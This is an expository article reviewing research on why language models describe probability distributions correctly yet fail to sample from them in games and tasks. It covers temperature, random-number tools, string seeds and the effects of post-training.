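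The step also overrode strong habits. When "sun" and "moon" each had a probability of 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" far more often. When "sun" was listed first but had a probability of 49%, the model never chose it.

In a practical example from the same paper, short pieces of genetic sequence match two genes, A and B, equally well. A program has already assigned 1,000 pieces to A and 1,500 to B, and the model must assign one more so that the totals reflect the genes' true activity. All five models in this test correctly worked out that A should get 40% of such pieces, but then gave it almost none. Over many pieces, this would make B look more active than it is.

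### Why temperature doesn't solve it

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each drawn at random according to probabilities the model gives. A setting called temperature makes these probabilities more or less even. Raising it doesn't reliably correct a model that randomises badly, because it evens out the probabilities regardless of which ones the user asked for.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that, for some requests, the logit of GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than 14 above that of the runner-up. Temperature divides this gap, and a 70–30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The temperature would therefore have to be about 14/0.85, or roughly 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

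In Foster's experiments with immediate answers, higher temperatures pushed the models' choices in the games towards an even split, whether or not that was correct. At k = 8, Gemma's share of Left when playing as Column rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium value of 12.5%. When a model reasons first, temperature has even less direct influence on the final choice, because the model has usually settled on it while reasoning.

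A language model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. When GPT-4o was asked 200 times to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time, though it gave the correct probabilities when asked once to describe the distribution. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for one sample at a time, including step-by-step instructions for a sampling algorithm, and all failed. The algorithm needs a random number, and the model's own numbers are not random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of replies, and when 42 was ruled out, it gave 37 in 52%.

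### What models do with their past choices

A model that sees its earlier answers can correct the overall frequency, but it usually does so by following a pattern. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of its previous choices. At π = 1/2, five of the six models chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they did this by switching letters after 80% to 99% of decisions. An opponent who always bet on a switch would usually win.

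The models also matched the target too exactly. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained five of each letter, while a fair coin would do this in about 12. At π = 1/3, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, while independent draws would do this in about 12.

Yang and Zhang saw the same self-correction within a single reply. When they asked for two answers, each with a 0.49 probability of being 1, the first was almost always 0 and the second almost always 1. When they asked for ten answers with a probability of 0.15, most models gave exactly one 1 far more often than the 35% expected by chance. Tennis players who switch too often make a milder version of this mistake.

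Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, show that players can get the frequencies right without randomising well. They had copies of four open models play matching pennies against each other for 50 rounds, with a prompt that stated the 50–50 equilibrium. When the models answered without reasoning, the three larger models (32 to 72 billion parameters) got the frequencies almost exactly right by alternating, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, drifted towards one action. In some runs without random sampling, both players had perfect frequencies, yet one won every round, as happens, for example, when both alternate in step and neither adapts.

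### Random numbers from outside

Foster also let the models request a random number between 0 and 1. To choose the named letter with the stated probability π, a model then only has to check whether the number is below π. All six models requested a number in nearly every decision of this task, and their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Perfect sampling would produce errors of 1.3 to 2.5 points by chance, so the tool almost completely removed the problem.

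It helped much less in the game, where the models had to choose their own mix and decide whether to use the tool. The last two columns of the table show estimates of how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn. Foster chose the opponent's best reply to each prompt from half of a model's answers and measured its payoff on the other half. The gains are averages over both roles, all prizes and all versions of the prompt.

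| Model | Requests a number as Row, k = 8 | Top as Row with the tool, k = 8 | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
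| Nemotron 3.5 | 92% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions at k = 2, where its reasoning favoured neither action, but rarely when Row's prize was larger. The opponent's gain therefore fell by half, even though Gemma's play at k = 8 barely changed.

Nemotron, by contrast, requested numbers almost every time, but as Column at k = 8 it still chose Left in 31% of replies instead of 12.5%. This is a serious error because Row can earn 8u if she knows that Column will play Left, compared with 1.875u in equilibrium. Column gains less from a predictable Row, earning at most 2u instead of 1.5u if Row always plays Top.

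For Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron, the opponent's remaining gain of about 4% to 14% is statistically distinguishable from zero. For Haiku and Luna it is not, but this doesn't prove that an opponent can't exploit them. Luna's estimate of 3.7% is almost the same as Qwen's 3.9%, and its uncertainty is larger because Foster collected a quarter as many replies. Haiku's near-equilibrium frequencies are better evidence that it mixed well.

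Foster concludes that someone who knows the right mix should give it to the model along with the tool. In a simpler design, which follows from the results of Jang and colleagues, the model outputs the probabilities once and an ordinary program makes the draws. Either way, someone still has to check that the mix is right.

### Deciding to randomise

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had earlier tried to isolate the decision to randomise. Two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both secretly pick an unused horse, and the faster horse wins a point, which the players split if they tie. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, because each of the opponent's horses then meets a random one, so the opponent can't gain by changing their order.

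Before each move, the system offered the model a randomly chosen horse, which it could take or ignore. The two weaker models mostly ignored the offer under every prompt. The three stronger ones, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, took it more often when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium and their opponent was also strong. They could therefore use a random choice when given this hint, but may not have discovered the need for one themselves. Against weak opponents, the strong models sensibly stopped randomising and exploited them. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so the experiment is better evidence of broad differences between models than of small ones.

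### A random string as a seed

A model without a tool can still get some randomness from its own text. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tell the model to write a random string first and then calculate its answer from the string. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, it could write "k7Q", add the standard character codes (107, 55 and 81) to get 243, and divide by 3. The remainder of 0 might stand for rock.

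The method works because adding the codes of many slightly biased characters nearly removes the bias. Suppose each character independently has an odd code with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. The probability that the sum of ten such codes is odd differs from one half by only 0.4¹⁰/2, or about 0.00005. An ordinary answer instead depends on a single choice whose outcome is nearly fixed in advance.

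Misaki and Akiba tested five models on making choices with stated probabilities. When asked for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, GPT-4o without the method scored exactly the same as a model that says tails every time. The method reduced GPT-4o's error, measured by a standard distance between distributions, by 92%. It reduced DeepSeek-R1's error by 98%, to about the level of a computer's random number generator.

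A model then played rock, paper, scissors against ten programs that look for patterns. Each match lasted 100 games, and the programs saw all past moves while the model saw none. With the string method, the model's average score was near zero, the value of the game. When prompted only to choose randomly, it scored lower, and when allowed to choose freely, it lost consistently.

The method needs a model that can do the arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail. The method can also fail with a larger model if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character, which may nearly always be the same.

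### What causes the failure

Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. Developers turn this into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with imitation of example answers and continues with training on human preferences or rewards. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models were better than their post-trained versions at generating random numbers and at playing rock, paper, scissors and hide-and-seek. The post-trained models favoured the number 7, for example, and became almost fully predictable in some game states.

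Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five stated distributions. They measured total variation distance, the share of probability in the wrong place, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave an answer with the highest stated probability would have an error of 0.54 on the five distributions, the same as Qwen after post-training. A model that ignored the stated probabilities and chose evenly among the options would have an error of 0.18, slightly lower than that of any base model. So although the base models vary their answers more, their lower error isn't good evidence that they follow the stated probabilities.

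Post-training seems to cause the loss of variety. Jang and colleagues added different fractions of post-training's weight changes to the base Qwen2.5 model, and the error rose with the fraction added. They kept the prompt the same, so the weights must have caused the rise. More training alone does not have this effect, since a version of the same base model with much further pretraining on code scored 0.17.

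It is harder to say which part of post-training is responsible. OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every stage, gives the most detailed evidence:

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Distance from the stated distributions |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After imitation of example answers | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

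Language models can get worse at randomising without reward optimisation. The imitation stage, which does not maximise a reward, accounts for about 40% of the total increase in error. Mistral's error also more than doubled, and its developers describe its post-training as imitation without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Reward maximisation may still contribute to the effect. The largest rise in OLMo came from direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and derives from reward maximisation with a KL penalty. The final stage is the clearest case of maximising a reward, but its rise of 0.031 is smaller than the change of 0.04 that a second random seed produced for Mistral's base model. The stages also came in a fixed order, so each later stage started from a model that the earlier ones had changed.

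Yang and Zhang suggest that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer produced or strengthened the step in their models, but they did not test this. A reward that scored each answer by its stated probability could have this effect, because always giving the likelier answer would earn more than matching the probabilities, as in the earlier example with two possible answers and one attempt. A judge who sees only one answer cannot tell whether the model sampled it correctly or always gives it, so to reward correct sampling, the judge would have to score many answers together.

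The demand for a single answer also matters. Foster's prompts require the model to end with one letter, and several of Yang and Zhang's include the words "MUST pick". When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers in one reply, the average came much closer to the requested rate, although the individual answers followed patterns. But the demand can't be the whole explanation, because Foster's models sampled well when they had the random number tool, even though they still had to end with one letter.

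Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for a cause inside the models, but they used the prisoner's dilemma, a game that needs no mixing. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The three larger models they tested always cooperated when answering without reasoning. In Llama-3-8B, which usually defected, they found a direction in the network's internal activity that controls the choice. Raising or lowering activity along this direction moved the model between near-certain cooperation and certain defection.

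The effect vanished when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it can't explain Foster's results, which came from games with neutral letters. But it shows that a game's wording, rather than its payoffs, can make a model depart from equilibrium.

None of these experiments trains the same base model on the same requests in different ways. A direct test would train one copy to imitate answers sampled at the stated rates, reward a second for single answers, and reward a third for whole batches of answers. If only the second copy collapsed to the likeliest answer, the cause would be how the reward scores answers. If the first collapsed too, the cause would be something that imitation and reward training share.
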